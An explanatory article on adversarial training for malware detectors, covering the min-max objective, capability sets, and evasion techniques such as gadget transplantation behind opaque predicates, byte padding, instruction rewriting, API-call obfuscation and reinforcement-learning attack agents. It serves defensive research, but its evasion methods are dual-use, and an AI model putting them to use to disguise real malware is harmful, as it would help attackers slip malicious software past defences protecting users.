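# Adversarial training with realisable attacks: training a classifier on changes an attacker can actually make

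## Evasion attacks, adversarial training and the gap between features and real inputs

Adversarial training with realisable attacks is a method of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. The defender attacks the classifier, gives every input that fooled it the correct label, and retrains the classifier with those inputs included. The attack may use only changes that a real attacker could make and that keep the input's true label the same. Researchers have developed the method mostly for malware detection, where a modified program is useless to the attacker if it no longer works.

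A classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns labels to new inputs. A malware detector labels programs as malicious or benign. Software first converts each program into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The classifier computes a score from this vector, not from the program itself, and a score above some threshold means "malicious". *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature list called Drebin as the standard for Android apps. Each entry is a one or a zero that records whether the app has a particular feature, such as a permission it requests, a system function it calls or a web address it contains. McFadden and colleagues kept the 10,000 most informative entries for their experiments.

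*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, the set of real objects (apps, documents, messages), from the feature space, the set of their numerical descriptions. A feature mapping φ takes an object z to its vector x = φ(z).

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives it the wrong label. If the attack works, the changed input is called an adversarial example. For malware, the wrong label is "benign", and the changed program must still do what the attacker built it to do, such as steal passwords or send premium-rate texts. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied detectors that counted about 100 keywords in PDF files, each marking a type of embedded object. In their simulation, an attacker who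 knew everything about a linear classifier could get almost any malicious file past it by adding as few as five to ten keywords.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its features, parameters and scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) lets a black-box attacker see the detector's confidence score, while McFadden and colleagues allow only the verdict, which they consider more realistic. Real attackers rarely have white-box access, but simulating it is useful because it gives an upper bound on the damage, as the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out. Defenders attacking their own model also have that access anyway.

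Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. McFadden and colleagues count only malware that every detector in the comparison caught before the attack, and they give the attacker twenty queries per sample. It also matters whether the disguised program still works. Scano and colleagues measured a success rate of 84% against Drebin for AdvDroidZero, an earlier Android attack, with forty queries. Their estimate fell to 48% once they accounted for apps whose behaviour the attack had damaged.

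### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. With the usual limit on the size of the change, their objective reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

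The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The loss L grows as the model with parameters θ moves away from the correct label y on the changed input x + δ. The condition under the maximum keeps the size of the change δ, measured by an Lp norm, at or below ε, so the allowed inputs form an Lp ball of radius ε around x. The choice of p determines how size is measured: with p = ∞ no single feature may move by more than ε, with p = 1 the total movement may not exceed ε, and the L0 version counts how many features change. The maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst change within the ball. The expectation averages that worst case over examples drawn from the data D, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem, to choose θ to minimise that average. The attacked input keeps the original label y.

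If the inner loss is small for an example, no change within the ball fools the model on it. That is a real guarantee, though only as good as the search for the maximum, which for a neural network is approximate. Projected gradient descent approximately solves the inner problem for images by computing how the loss varies with each pixel, moving every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulling the result back to the nearest point of the ball if it has strayed outside (the projection Π):

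$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

The loss levels off after a modest number of repetitions, and the model trains on the resulting image. In 2017, networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on the small colour photographs in CIFAR10 under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried. Nine years later, McFadden and colleagues still count adversarial training among the few defences that have consistently held up in experiments.

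For images, every point in the ball with pixel values in the permitted range is a valid input, because any grid of such values is an image. The original label also remains correct, because a change too small to notice doesn't alter what the picture shows. For a program, closeness in feature space guarantees neither a valid input nor the same label, so some other set has to replace the ball.

Write C for the capability set, the list of realisable transformations credited to the attacker. A realisable transformation is a change that an attacker can make to the real object and that leaves it working and its true label unchanged (Pierazzi and colleagues also require that the result look plausible and survive preprocessing). Write R_C(z) for the reachable set, meaning everything obtainable from the object z by applying transformations from C one after another, z itself included. The objective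 becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{z'\in R_C(z)} L(\theta,\,\varphi(z'),\,y)\Big]$$

The average, the loss and the outer minimum are unchanged, but the maximum is now taken over real objects, and φ converts each object into features only after the attacker has modified it. McFadden and colleagues write the same idea in terms of vectors, with Δ(x) for the set of admissible variants of a sample x. The radius ε no longer appears. A defender may still cap the number of transformations, but the cap reflects the attacker's patience or resources and has no bearing on whether the label is right. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes malware authors as facing hard limits on what their changes may break, but only soft limits on how many changes they make.

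### The inverse mapping problem

Projected gradient descent cannot solve the new inner problem, because it takes steps in feature space and the attacker has to deliver a program. Drebin's feature vectors contain only ones and zeros, so a small step away from zero gives a value that no app can have. Biggio and colleagues suggest fixing this by moving to whichever permitted neighbour best follows the gradient. A larger problem remains, because even a vector of ones and zeros may not correspond to any working app. Finding an object that has a desired feature vector is called the inverse mapping problem, and for programs there is generally no way to solve it, since φ discards most of the information in its input.

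φ is not surjective, meaning that some points in feature space correspond to no executable, as Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tarallo*. Pierazzi and colleagues add that it is usually not injective either, since different objects can share a vector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call their mapping injective. That may be defensible for the long behaviour reports they work with, but it cannot be true of Drebin, where two apps that make the same calls in a different order get the same vector. The disagreement over injectivity matters little here, because a gradient attack fails when it produces a vector that corresponds to no program, and nobody disputes that such vectors exist.

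A 2025 competition in Android malware detection had separate tracks for altered feature vectors and altered apps. *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes a detector designed under the competition's rules, explains that the tracks were separate because a vector can evade the model even if no one can build a working app that matches it.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, consider a PDF detector whose features include whether a file contains a certain object and how large the file is. Suppose the object is typical of harmless documents and the detector also scores smaller files as more harmless. Following the gradient would then mean changing the object's feature from 0 to 1 and reducing the file size. But adding an object makes a file larger, so an attacker who adds the object and changes nothing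 else cannot produce that feature vector.

Often a feature is hard to change in only one direction. An attacker turns a zero into a one by adding something, such as a permission or code that never runs, but McFadden and colleagues observe that turning a one into a zero may mean removing code that the malware needs.

The size of the gap depends on the features. The keyword counts that Biggio and colleagues attacked create only a small gap, since an attacker who wants three more of some keyword can insert three more objects. Features built from n-grams (short runs of consecutive symbols) are much harder to invert, because inserting one symbol changes several overlapping runs. Other detectors record a program's behaviour while it runs. Digregorio and colleagues found that the same malware can behave quite differently from one execution to the next, so a single program has several possible feature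 vectors, and a disguise computed for one may fail on another.

### Side-effect features

Even when a real change produces the feature the attacker wanted, it tends to produce others as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker was after and T the transformation applied to the object, the vector that comes out is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta,$$

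where η collects everything that came along with δ. An inserted system call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, and each of these can switch on a feature of its own. The growth of the PDF file is a side effect in the same sense. Since η follows no gradient, it may push the score in either direction.

Scano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear detector that has three features and an attacker who may apply one transformation. Going by the weights alone, the attacker should hide feature 2, but the transformation that hides it also introduces feature 3, whose weight cancels the gain. A transformation that looks less promising is the better choice because it lowers the malware score by 0.5 overall.

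They also measured side effects on real apps by rerunning Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack, which copies slices of code from harmless apps into malware. Against Drebin, the attack recorded an average of 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps had 20.7. Against SecSVM, a hardened relative of Drebin, it recorded 13.3, but the finished apps had 26.6. The recorded counts covered the copied slices but left out the further code that the attack imported to satisfy their dependencies.

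Pierazzi and colleagues had thought it infeasible to work out such effects in advance. Scano and colleagues did so for Drebin, using much smaller edits and a string search that lists the features each edit affects. Part of the difficulty therefore came from imprecise tools, at least where the features are as easy to interpret as Drebin's.

### Possible vectors, valid inputs and reachable inputs

Discussions of evasion often conflate three sets: all possible feature vectors, the vectors of valid inputs, and the vectors of inputs reachable from a given starting point. A toy detector with three yes-or-no features illustrates the difference. The features record whether an app contains a web address, an encrypted (https) web address, and an advertising library. There are eight possible vectors, but only six belong to valid apps, because an app cannot contain an https address without containing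 a web address.

Suppose a piece of malware contains one unencrypted address and none of the other features, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). The attacker can add things but not remove them, and the only advertising library available contains an https address. The attacker can leave the malware unchanged, add an https address to get (1, 1, 0), or add the library to get (1, 1, 1), so only three vectors are reachable. A working app can have the vector (1, 0, 1), but this attacker cannot make one from this malware.

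If the inner maximum ranged over all valid inputs instead of only the reachable ones, training would waste computing time and teach the model to flag benign programs. A calculator app, for example, is a valid input that a good detector scores as benign, so few inputs have a higher loss under the label "malicious". The maximum would therefore select something like the calculator, and the model would learn to flag calculators as malicious. The reachable set excludes the calculator because no sequence of behaviour-preserving changes turns a password stealer into one.

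A reachable set may contain no evasions. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic malware as training data, points out that an attack on a single sample will fail under any search method if no admissible variant escapes the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack on an object can exist only if there is also a feature-space attack that respects the limits the real object imposes on its features. An exhaustive feature-space search that finds no such attack can therefore rule out a real one. If the search does find one, that does not show that anyone could build the evading program, because a feature-space attack may have no real counterpart.

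### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

Distance in feature space is a weak indicator of whether a program still works after a change. Tong and colleagues note that an attacker can insert many no-ops (instructions that do nothing), moving a program a long way in feature space without affecting its malicious function. They also note that removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF is a minimal change but may disable the attack. Similarly, the overview *PDF-Malware* (2021) says that removing whole objects usually alters what the file does, while adding empty ones usually does not.

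Scano and colleagues tested these attacks on Android apps. The code-copying attack altered 913.5 components per app on average and made the files about 24% larger. After two repairs to its software, 32 of 50 apps still behaved as they had before the attack, according to the paper's table (its text gives 38). ADE, another earlier attack, edits individual strings, calls and class names, and only 8 of the 50 apps it modified kept working. One of its faults was that it put a web address into a register (a slot for temporary data) that could not hold text. These failures come from particular software and don't show that small edits are unworkable, since the small edits that Scano and colleagues designed preserved behaviour in 46 of 50 apps. Every ADE app in the test had passed the basic installation check, so finding out whether a modified app still works requires running it.

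## Defining the transformations an attacker can perform

The reachable set contains only what the capability set C can produce, so the defender has to define C before running any attacks. McFadden and colleagues keep C separate from the attacker's strategy for choosing among the changes in C. Papers on evasion often introduce a new capability set and a new strategy together, which makes it unclear which of the two raised the attack success rate.

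### Four conditions on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack on real objects to specify four conditions. One is the set of available transformations, which are the changes the attacker can make automatically. For an image, each pixel must stay a whole number from 0 to 255. For a program, the attacker might be able to insert calls that have no effect, but not to delete existing calls. This condition rules out changes that can be made to a feature vector but not to the object itself.

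Preserved semantics means that the object still does what it did before. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the condition through a suite of tests. An object z and its modified version T(z) count as equivalent if every test gives the same result on both. This condition can be checked, but a weak suite can miss changes that break the program.

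Plausibility requires the modified object to look genuine to a person who inspects it. This rules out, for example, a call whose result the rest of the program never uses. Checking plausibility usually takes human judgement. One group that disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers to find out whether the result looked hand-written.

An attack is robust to preprocessing if it survives any cleaning the defender may do before classification. A cleaning step A should leave the modified input T(z) unchanged, so A(T(z)) = T(z). An early Android attack fails this requirement because it added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, and a filter for unused permissions could remove them.

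For training, availability and preserved semantics matter most, because they determine whether an example can exist and whether its label is right. Malware that looks odd to an analyst, or that a filter would have cleaned up, is still correctly labelled as malware, so training on it wastes some effort on attacks that would have failed anyway but does not teach the model anything false.

### Reports of a program's behaviour

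Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a training method called AutoRobust for a classifier used in a commercial antivirus product. The classifier reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files. Their sandbox ran each program for 150 seconds and summarised its behaviour in 13 categories, listing each distinct entry once, in no particular order. The table groups the categories and gives the changes that AutoRobust allows.

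| Entries in the report | Add | Replace | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files (all, read, written, deleted) | yes | yes | no |
| Registry keys, which hold Windows settings (all, read, written, deleted) | yes | yes | no |
| Executed commands | yes | yes | no |
| API calls, meaning the system functions a program uses | yes | no | no |
| Mutexes, named locks that coordinate running programs | yes | yes | no |
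| Background services (created, started) | yes | yes | no |

An attacker can add an entry by making the malware do something extra, such as opening one more file or calling one more function and ignoring the result. The attacker can replace an entry if it is a name that the malware's author could have chosen differently. Replacing an API call may break the malware, because the call does part of the program's work. For example, malware that needs to write to the disk may never do so if it calls some other function instead. Removing an entry means removing something the program does. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues consider that possible only by rewriting the source code, which they assume the attacker cannot do.

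Replacing a name in one place usually means replacing it elsewhere too. Suppose a program called malicious.exe uses a Windows tool to let itself through the firewall. The command that changes the firewall rule has to stay, but the file name inside it can become hello.exe. The program also wrote that file to the disk and later ran it, so the old name appears in the report's entries for files and written files, and in other commands. AutoRobust searches the whole report and changes every occurrence, because otherwise the report would describe a program that opened the firewall for one file and then ran another.

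The rules for a new name depend on the category. A mutex can have any name, and a file needs a valid path. A command may reflect earlier renamings but may not acquire random new contents, because these could crash the program. The paper prints one disguised report in which C:\vbxjf.exe has become C:\surgeproof\marionette.exe in all three places it occurred. The same report contains a path more than fifty folders deep, made of random English words. This path is far longer than the 260 characters normally allowed by Windows 7, which the sandbox ran. A program can use a special method to request longer paths, so the entry may be possible, but it would hardly look plausible to an analyst.

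### Code copied from harmless Android apps

For Android, the usual capability set consists of gadgets, which are self-contained pieces of code taken from benign apps. Moving them into malware is called gadget transplantation. In Pierazzi and colleagues' version, the attacker starts with a feature that the detector associates with benign apps, such as a particular screen, and finds a donor app that has it.

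The software starts at the line of code where the feature occurs and works forward, collecting every function that the code calls, directly or indirectly. These functions make up the organ. It then works backward from the same line to collect the statements that prepare its inputs, and these statements make up the vein. For instance, a call that opens a screen needs an object describing which screen to open, and the vein builds that object. The software inserts the vein between two statements of an existing class in the malware, choosing the class so that no part of the app becomes conspicuously more complex than the rest.

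The copied code never runs because it sits behind a condition that is always false. The malware should therefore behave as before, while a detector that reads the code without running it still finds the benign features. An obvious condition such as "if 1 equals 2" would fail the preprocessing requirement, because standard tools delete code they can identify as unreachable. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore use opaque predicates, which are conditions whose outcome the attacker knows but an analysis tool can't easily determine.

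A gadget might register the app as a PDF reader, and users would then see the malware offered whenever they opened a PDF. Pierazzi and colleagues left out such registrations. They also rejected any gadget that needed more than one new permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous.

McFadden and colleagues turned gadgets from earlier work into a fixed list. How many are useful depends on which features the detector uses. In the list, 3,143 gadgets change at least one Drebin feature, 4,804 change at least one feature in APIGraph, which groups API calls with similar functions, and 1,739 change at least one of RAMDA's 379 features. At each step, the software blocks gadgets that would add nothing new or would conflict with one already chosen. McFadden and colleagues computed each gadget's effect on the features beforehand, so they could run their attacks on feature vectors without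 building an app each time. This shortcut is only as accurate as the recorded effects, and those from the original transplantation attack left out much of what the finished apps contained.

A list of gadgets only lets the attacker add features to an app. Scano and colleagues also let the attacker hide features the app already has. Their software renames the app's own components, encrypts web addresses, and disguises API calls in two steps. It first routes a call through a wrapper function, then makes the app look up the real function by name while running. Doing these steps in the wrong order can crash the app. Hiding features turns some ones in a Drebin vector into zeros, so the attacker can reach vectors that no combination of gadgets can produce.

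Their additions are also much smaller than gadgets. They insert only API calls that take no parameters, so they don't have to import code to supply inputs, and they mark new app components as disabled so that Android doesn't look for the components' missing code. Before each attack, the software tries to build the app with all the candidate changes at once. If the build fails, it splits the candidates into smaller groups and tries again until it finds the ones that caused the failure.

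### Bytes and instructions in Windows programs

Some detectors read a program file directly as a sequence of bytes instead of using hand-made features. The attacker then has almost direct control over the classifier's input, but changing a byte at random will probably break the program. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, avoided this by leaving every meaningful byte unchanged. In their main experiment, they added a block of at most 999 bytes, either at the end of the file or in unused space between its parts. The program never executes the block, so the attacker can fill it with whatever bytes lower the malware score most. Around 99% of the modified files evaded a detector called MalConv.

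In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained detectors on this attack, which they call Kreuk, and on two that alter the executable code itself. Disp (displacement) moves some instructions elsewhere in the file and adds jumps to them and back. It fills the gap with instructions that have no overall effect, and the attacker can choose these to mislead the detector. IPR (in-place randomisation) rewrites instructions where they are without changing the file's length, for example by substituting equivalent instructions or using different registers, the processor's temporary storage slots.

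The three attacks differ in how easily preprocessing can undo them. A defender can blank out every byte that the program doesn't execute, which defeats Kreuk unless the attacker conceals which bytes those are. In principle, the defender can reverse IPR by applying the same rewriting rules until each file reaches a standard form, but doing this for every incoming file is slow. Disp is harder to undo because the attacker can fill the gaps with opaque predicates instead of instructions that plainly do nothing. Lucas and colleagues note that Kreuk and Disp have no explicit requirements on plausibility or preprocessing. In their experiments, the attacker could enlarge a file by 1, 3 or 5% with either attack.

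These transformations only work on 32-bit Windows programs that haven't been packed (compressed or encrypted to hide the code). IPR and Disp also need files that a standard tool can translate back into instructions. Lucas and colleagues further required the original detector to classify a file correctly and with high confidence. About 63% of the malicious files and 28% of the benign files in their training data met all the requirements. The training included no adversarial versions of the rest, even if a real attacker could have modified them.

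### Keeping the label correct

The defender can make sure that modified malware is still malware in two ways. One is to restrict C to changes that preserve behaviour by construction, meaning that reasoning about the change itself is enough to establish that it doesn't alter what the program does. For example, changing bytes that the processor never reaches cannot affect the program's behaviour. The other is to run the program before and after the change and compare its behaviour.

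An argument by construction covers every program and every execution, including behaviour that no test would trigger. It also takes little work, since the defender makes it only once. But it applies only to the transformation as designed, and the software that produces the training examples may not implement the design correctly. Transplantation is harmless by construction, yet when Scano and colleagues ran apps that the attack had modified, many no longer worked properly. Lucas and colleagues found a bug in the existing software for IPR and Disp that sometimes transformed the same bytes twice and may have broken some programs. Fixing it made no noticeable difference to the attack success rate. The detector never runs the file, so an attack can have a high success rate even if the disguised programs are broken.

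Running the programs catches such faults only if the test checks that the malicious part still works. An app may start normally and show its usual screens while the malicious part, which often runs in the background, has stopped working. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their modified apps on an emulator, a simulated phone, which they call a smoke test. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier Android attacks and found that none had compared the calls an app made before and after modification. Some papers had checked only that the app could be rebuilt.

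One test of whether a modified app still behaves like the original runs both versions on a physical phone, because malware often detects emulators and hides its malicious behaviour on them. A program operates both versions in the same systematic order while other tools record crashes and security-relevant API calls. The modified app passes if it has no fatal errors, the inserted code leaves no trace in the log, and the functions the original called also appear in the new recording.

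Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, which makes it harder to check whether a modification changed its behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues ran each Windows program five times before and five times after inserting API calls. A modified program passed if every call that appeared in all five original runs also appeared in at least one of its own runs. The insertion method was designed to preserve behaviour by saving and restoring the processor's state around each new call and supplying valid parameters, but only 89% of the programs passed. They treat 89% as a lower bound, since some mismatches may come from natural variation. The figure could also be too high, because the comparison ignores the order of the calls.

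How much the results change when attacks are tested for preserved behaviour depends on the transformations. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes attacks on models that look for security flaws in source code. Its test compiles the original and modified code and runs both on the same inputs. Flawed code must fail in the same way as before, and sound code must produce the same output. The measured success rate was 97.83–98.82% without requiring preserved behaviour and 96.35–97.62% with that requirement. Both ranges cover only the cases where the test was conclusive. The drop is much smaller than the one Scano and colleagues found for AdvDroidZero, so a defender cannot correct for missing tests by lowering every reported success rate by the same amount.

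AutoRobust relies almost entirely on construction to keep its edits feasible. Its training loop edits reports and never rebuilds the malware, because rerunning every modified program would have taken years. To show that the edits were feasible, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues modified the sandbox's monitoring software to intercept a program's calls and substitute new names as the program ran. A shared table recorded every renaming, so later calls to the same file used the new name. They then checked a few execution traces by hand and found the malicious behaviour intact.

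This is reasonable evidence that consistent renaming can work, but weak evidence about how often it fails. If an edit broke one program in ten, five manual checks would find no broken programs 59% of the time. The demonstration also placed the renaming code in the sandbox, whereas an attacker would have to pack it into the malware, where the code could add its own entries to the report. The sandbox had no internet connection, so the comparison missed any behaviour that needs one.

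### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If C is too wide, some training examples are inputs that no attacker can produce, and others carry the wrong label. For example, the Android attack ADE broke most of the apps it modified. A defender who trained on its output would label every modified app malicious, even though some might no longer be able to harm anyone. The model would then learn to flag programs for features that remain after the malicious function is gone.

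If C is too narrow, the training examples are all sound, but they leave out some real attacks. This mistake is harder to notice than including a transformation that breaks programs, which the defender can find by running the modified programs. Testing the listed transformations can't reveal a missing one, and neither can measuring the attack success rate with the same C. McFadden and colleagues found that the protection from training weakens as the attacker's set grows beyond the defender's.

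Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the changes in their table as everything an attacker can do to the reports, which seems too strong. They exclude removals because these would require changing the source code, but the attackers they have in mind include people who write malware, who have the source code. The ban on replacing API calls is also stricter than practice, since Digregorio and colleagues cite older attacks on intrusion detection systems that swapped some system calls for equivalent ones. The ban keeps the labels correct but leaves a known technique out of training.

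The list of transformations cannot be complete, because the equivalence of programs is undecidable. For example, a program that performs a long calculation and then does X behaves like a program that simply does X only if the calculation ends. A general method for checking equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary calculation ends, and no general method can do that.

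Despite undecidability, a defender can still prove that particular changes are safe. But for programs with unlimited memory, no finite list of safe, automatic changes can turn a program into every program equivalent to it. If one could, a computer could list all the equivalents by applying the changes in every possible order, and the Rice–Shapiro theorem in computability theory implies that no computer can produce such a list.

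The argument is an idealisation because real computers have limited memory, but the number of possible programs is still far too large for this limit to help the defender. More importantly, the detector receives only a program's features. Two programs with the same feature vector are identical to it, so an unlisted change leaves a gap in the training only when it produces a vector that the listed changes cannot.

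## Searching for a sequence of transformations that evades the model

Once the defender has fixed the capability set C, the inner maximisation becomes a search over sequences of transformations. The attacker applies T₁ to the object z, then T₂ to the result, and so on, and has to decide which transformations to use and when to stop. Pierazzi and colleagues express the goal through the detector's scores. With two labels, the attacker looks for

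$$\min_{T_1,\dots,T_n\in C}\;\big[h_{\text{mal}}(x')-h_{\text{ben}}(x')\big],\qquad x'=\varphi\big(T_n(\cdots T_1(z)\cdots)\big),$$

where h_mal and h_ben are the scores for "malicious" and "benign". The program evades the detector once the difference drops below zero. For the usual loss functions, lowering this difference raises the loss, so the defender can use the same search to find the worst case.

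An attacker cannot try every sequence. McFadden and colleagues' list for Drebin has 3,143 gadgets. Even if order doesn't matter, there are about 2.6 × 10²⁸ ways to choose ten of them, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 800 billion years. Excluding conflicting gadgets still leaves far too many combinations to test. In AutoRobust, the attacker can also invent new file names, so the number of possible edits has no fixed limit.

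A practical search examines only a tiny part of the reachable set. Any evasion it finds is a real weakness in the model, but it may miss evasions that exist, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum. A defender who trains with a poor search corrects only the mistakes that search can find.

### Adding the most effective gadgets first

Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack, which McFadden and colleagues call APG, is greedy. It ranks the gadgets by how much each would lower the malware score and adds them in that order. For a linear detector, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, a gadget's effect is the sum of the weights of the features it switches on. McFadden and colleagues' version for neural networks estimates the effect from changes in the score.

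A greedy search can fail when gadgets interfere with one another. Suppose a program has a malware score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. Gadget A lowers the score by 0.3, and gadgets B and C lower it by 0.25 each, but A conflicts with both B and C. The greedy search adds A, can add nothing more, and stops at 0.6. Adding B and C would have brought the score to 0.4. Such conflicts occur because two gadgets may contain Java classes that can't coexist in one app. A greedy search can also overlook gadgets that lower the score substantially only when combined.

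In one of McFadden and colleagues' tests, the attacker planned each attack on a surrogate, a model of the same type as the target but trained on different data. APG evaded a linear detector 99.1% of the time and SecSVM, a hardened variant, 98.7% of the time. Its success rate fell to 65.8% against a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and to 25.2% against DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. But it evaded DeepDrebin, a simpler neural network, 94.5% of the time.

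### Mutating a population of files

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, software that disguises malicious PDF files with a genetic search. The search needs only the detector's score, not its weights. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. EvadeML creates a population of 48 variants of the malicious file and changes each object in them with probability 0.1. It deletes the object, inserts another after it, or replaces it (which Tong and colleagues call a swap), with equal probability. The new objects come from three harmless PDFs that the detector scored as especially benign.

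Random deletions break many of the files. EvadeML therefore opens every variant in a PDF reader inside a sandbox and checks whether it still tries to contact the same web addresses and servers as the original. It then gives each variant a fitness value. For PDFrate, a detector whose malware score runs from 0 to 1, the fitness is

$$\text{fitness}(z')=\begin{cases}0.5-\text{score}(z') & \text{if the malicious behaviour survives,}\\ \text{the lowest possible value} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

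EvadeML keeps the fitter variants for the next generation. It replaces each broken variant with the original file, the best variant so far or the best variant of the previous generation, chosen at random. It then mutates the files again, and stops when a variant has positive fitness or after 20 generations. If no variant has succeeded by then, EvadeML will have tested about a thousand variants of the file in the sandbox.

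The sandbox check allows the attack to use deletions. Most attacks on PDF detectors allow only insertions, because deleting an object might remove the malicious part. But the check also restricts the attack to malware that shows malicious behaviour in the sandbox. Of 9,688 malicious files whose code contained network calls, only 1,414 showed any network activity there.

EvadeML also records the mutations that worked, or that came closest, and tries them on the next file. Reusing a mutation often works. Inserting one particular page was enough to disguise 155 of the 500 files in the experiment. Xu and colleagues reported that EvadeML evaded both PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, with all 500 files. Tong and colleagues later found that a software fault had supplied the wrong feature vectors in the Hidost test. With the fault corrected, they measured an 84% success rate against that version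 of Hidost.

### Keeping valid edits that follow the gradient

If the detector is a neural network that reads raw bytes, a white-box attacker can compute a gradient. The network MalConv represents each byte by an embedding of eight numbers, and the gradient gives the direction to move each embedding to raise the loss. In the Kreuk attack, the attacker moves the embeddings of the added bytes in that direction, then replaces each added byte with the one whose embedding is nearest to the result. Changing working code this way would almost certainly break it.

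Disp and IPR instead generate a valid edit first and use the gradient to decide whether to keep it. The software goes through the program one function at a time. For each candidate edit, it works out the change Δe in the embeddings and compares it with the gradient g of the loss. It keeps the edit if the cosine similarity is positive:

$$\frac{\Delta e\cdot g}{\|\Delta e\|\,\|g\|}>0$$

A positive value means the edit moves the embeddings at least partly in the direction that raises the loss. This is only a rough guide, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a byte makes a larger one. An iteration is one pass through the program, and Lucas and colleagues allow an attacker up to 200. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the large number of iterations to the edits being generated at random, so that finding suitable ones depends on chance.

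Disp also has to keep the file from growing too much. According to *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), it sets a total number of bytes to move and tries to take an equal share from each function.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether a defender could train on random valid edits instead of gradient-guided ones. Before adversarial training, Disp attacks succeeded 90% of the time. Training on files with random Disp edits reduced this to 78%, while training on files with gradient-guided edits reduced it to 13%. The guided examples took at most 20% longer to generate. The random examples were just as valid and also correctly labelled, so the difference came from the gradient-guided search.

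### Evasion as a series of decisions

Greedy and gradient-guided attacks start a new search for each program. Reinforcement learning instead trains software, called an agent, on many programs. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next transformation, and improves it with experience. The attacker can then apply the policy to programs that weren't used in training.

The usual formulation is a Markov decision process. The state s_t describes the modified program after t steps, and the action a_t is the agent's next choice. The transition function determines which state follows, and the reward r_t is a number that the agent receives for the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward,

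$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor γ, typically just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. One attempt to disguise one program is called an episode.

AutoRobust's state consists of 32 numbers, which the classifier computes from the behaviour report in the layer before its output stage. An action combines three choices that the agent makes simultaneously:

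| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What to do | Add an entry; replace an entry; replace the entries that an explainer identifies as important |
| Where to do it | One of the report's 13 categories |
| How to form a replacement | Random characters; an English word; a word from benign reports; a random mixture of these for longer strings such as file paths |

The agent takes new entries from benign reports and adds common entries more often than rare ones. The reports have about 1,000 entries on average, most of which may have little influence on the verdict. A separate tool, the explainer, helps the agent find the influential ones. The explainer ranks the branches of a report by their estimated importance, then searches for a minimal selection that the classifier scores within a set tolerance of the whole report.

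The explainer doesn't account for what an attacker can change, so it may pick out, for example, an API call that AutoRobust's rules don't allow the agent to replace. The software blocks any such move, and in some versions also penalises the agent for attempting it. For allowed changes, the reward is the fall in the malware score plus the rise in the benign score, sometimes with a small deduction for each step. An episode ends when the report evades the classifier or the agent reaches a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. These limits are generous, since Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that as few as ten changes were often enough to fool the original classifier.

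### When to modify and when to submit

REPLICANT's state is the app's current feature vector. At each step, the agent first chooses whether to modify the app or submit it to the detector. If it chooses to modify, a second part of the policy selects a gadget. Separating these decisions is useful in a black-box attack because each submission uses up a query, and the agent can add several gadgets before submitting the app.

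The agent loses one point for every modification and every failed submission, and gains 100 points for an evasion. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a success always outweighs the penalties. Early in training, however, nearly every submission fails, so the agent could learn never to submit. The software therefore forces a submission every ten steps during training, with no penalty if it fails. A forced submission that succeeds earns no reward, which encourages the agent to submit before it is forced to.

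The agent has thousands of gadgets to choose from and would waste much of its training on ones that don't apply, so REPLICANT masks redundant and conflicting gadgets. The policy network gives every gadget a number, which the software converts into a probability. The software removes the masked gadgets before this conversion, so the agent never selects them. It also stops the agent from submitting the same version of an app twice in a row.

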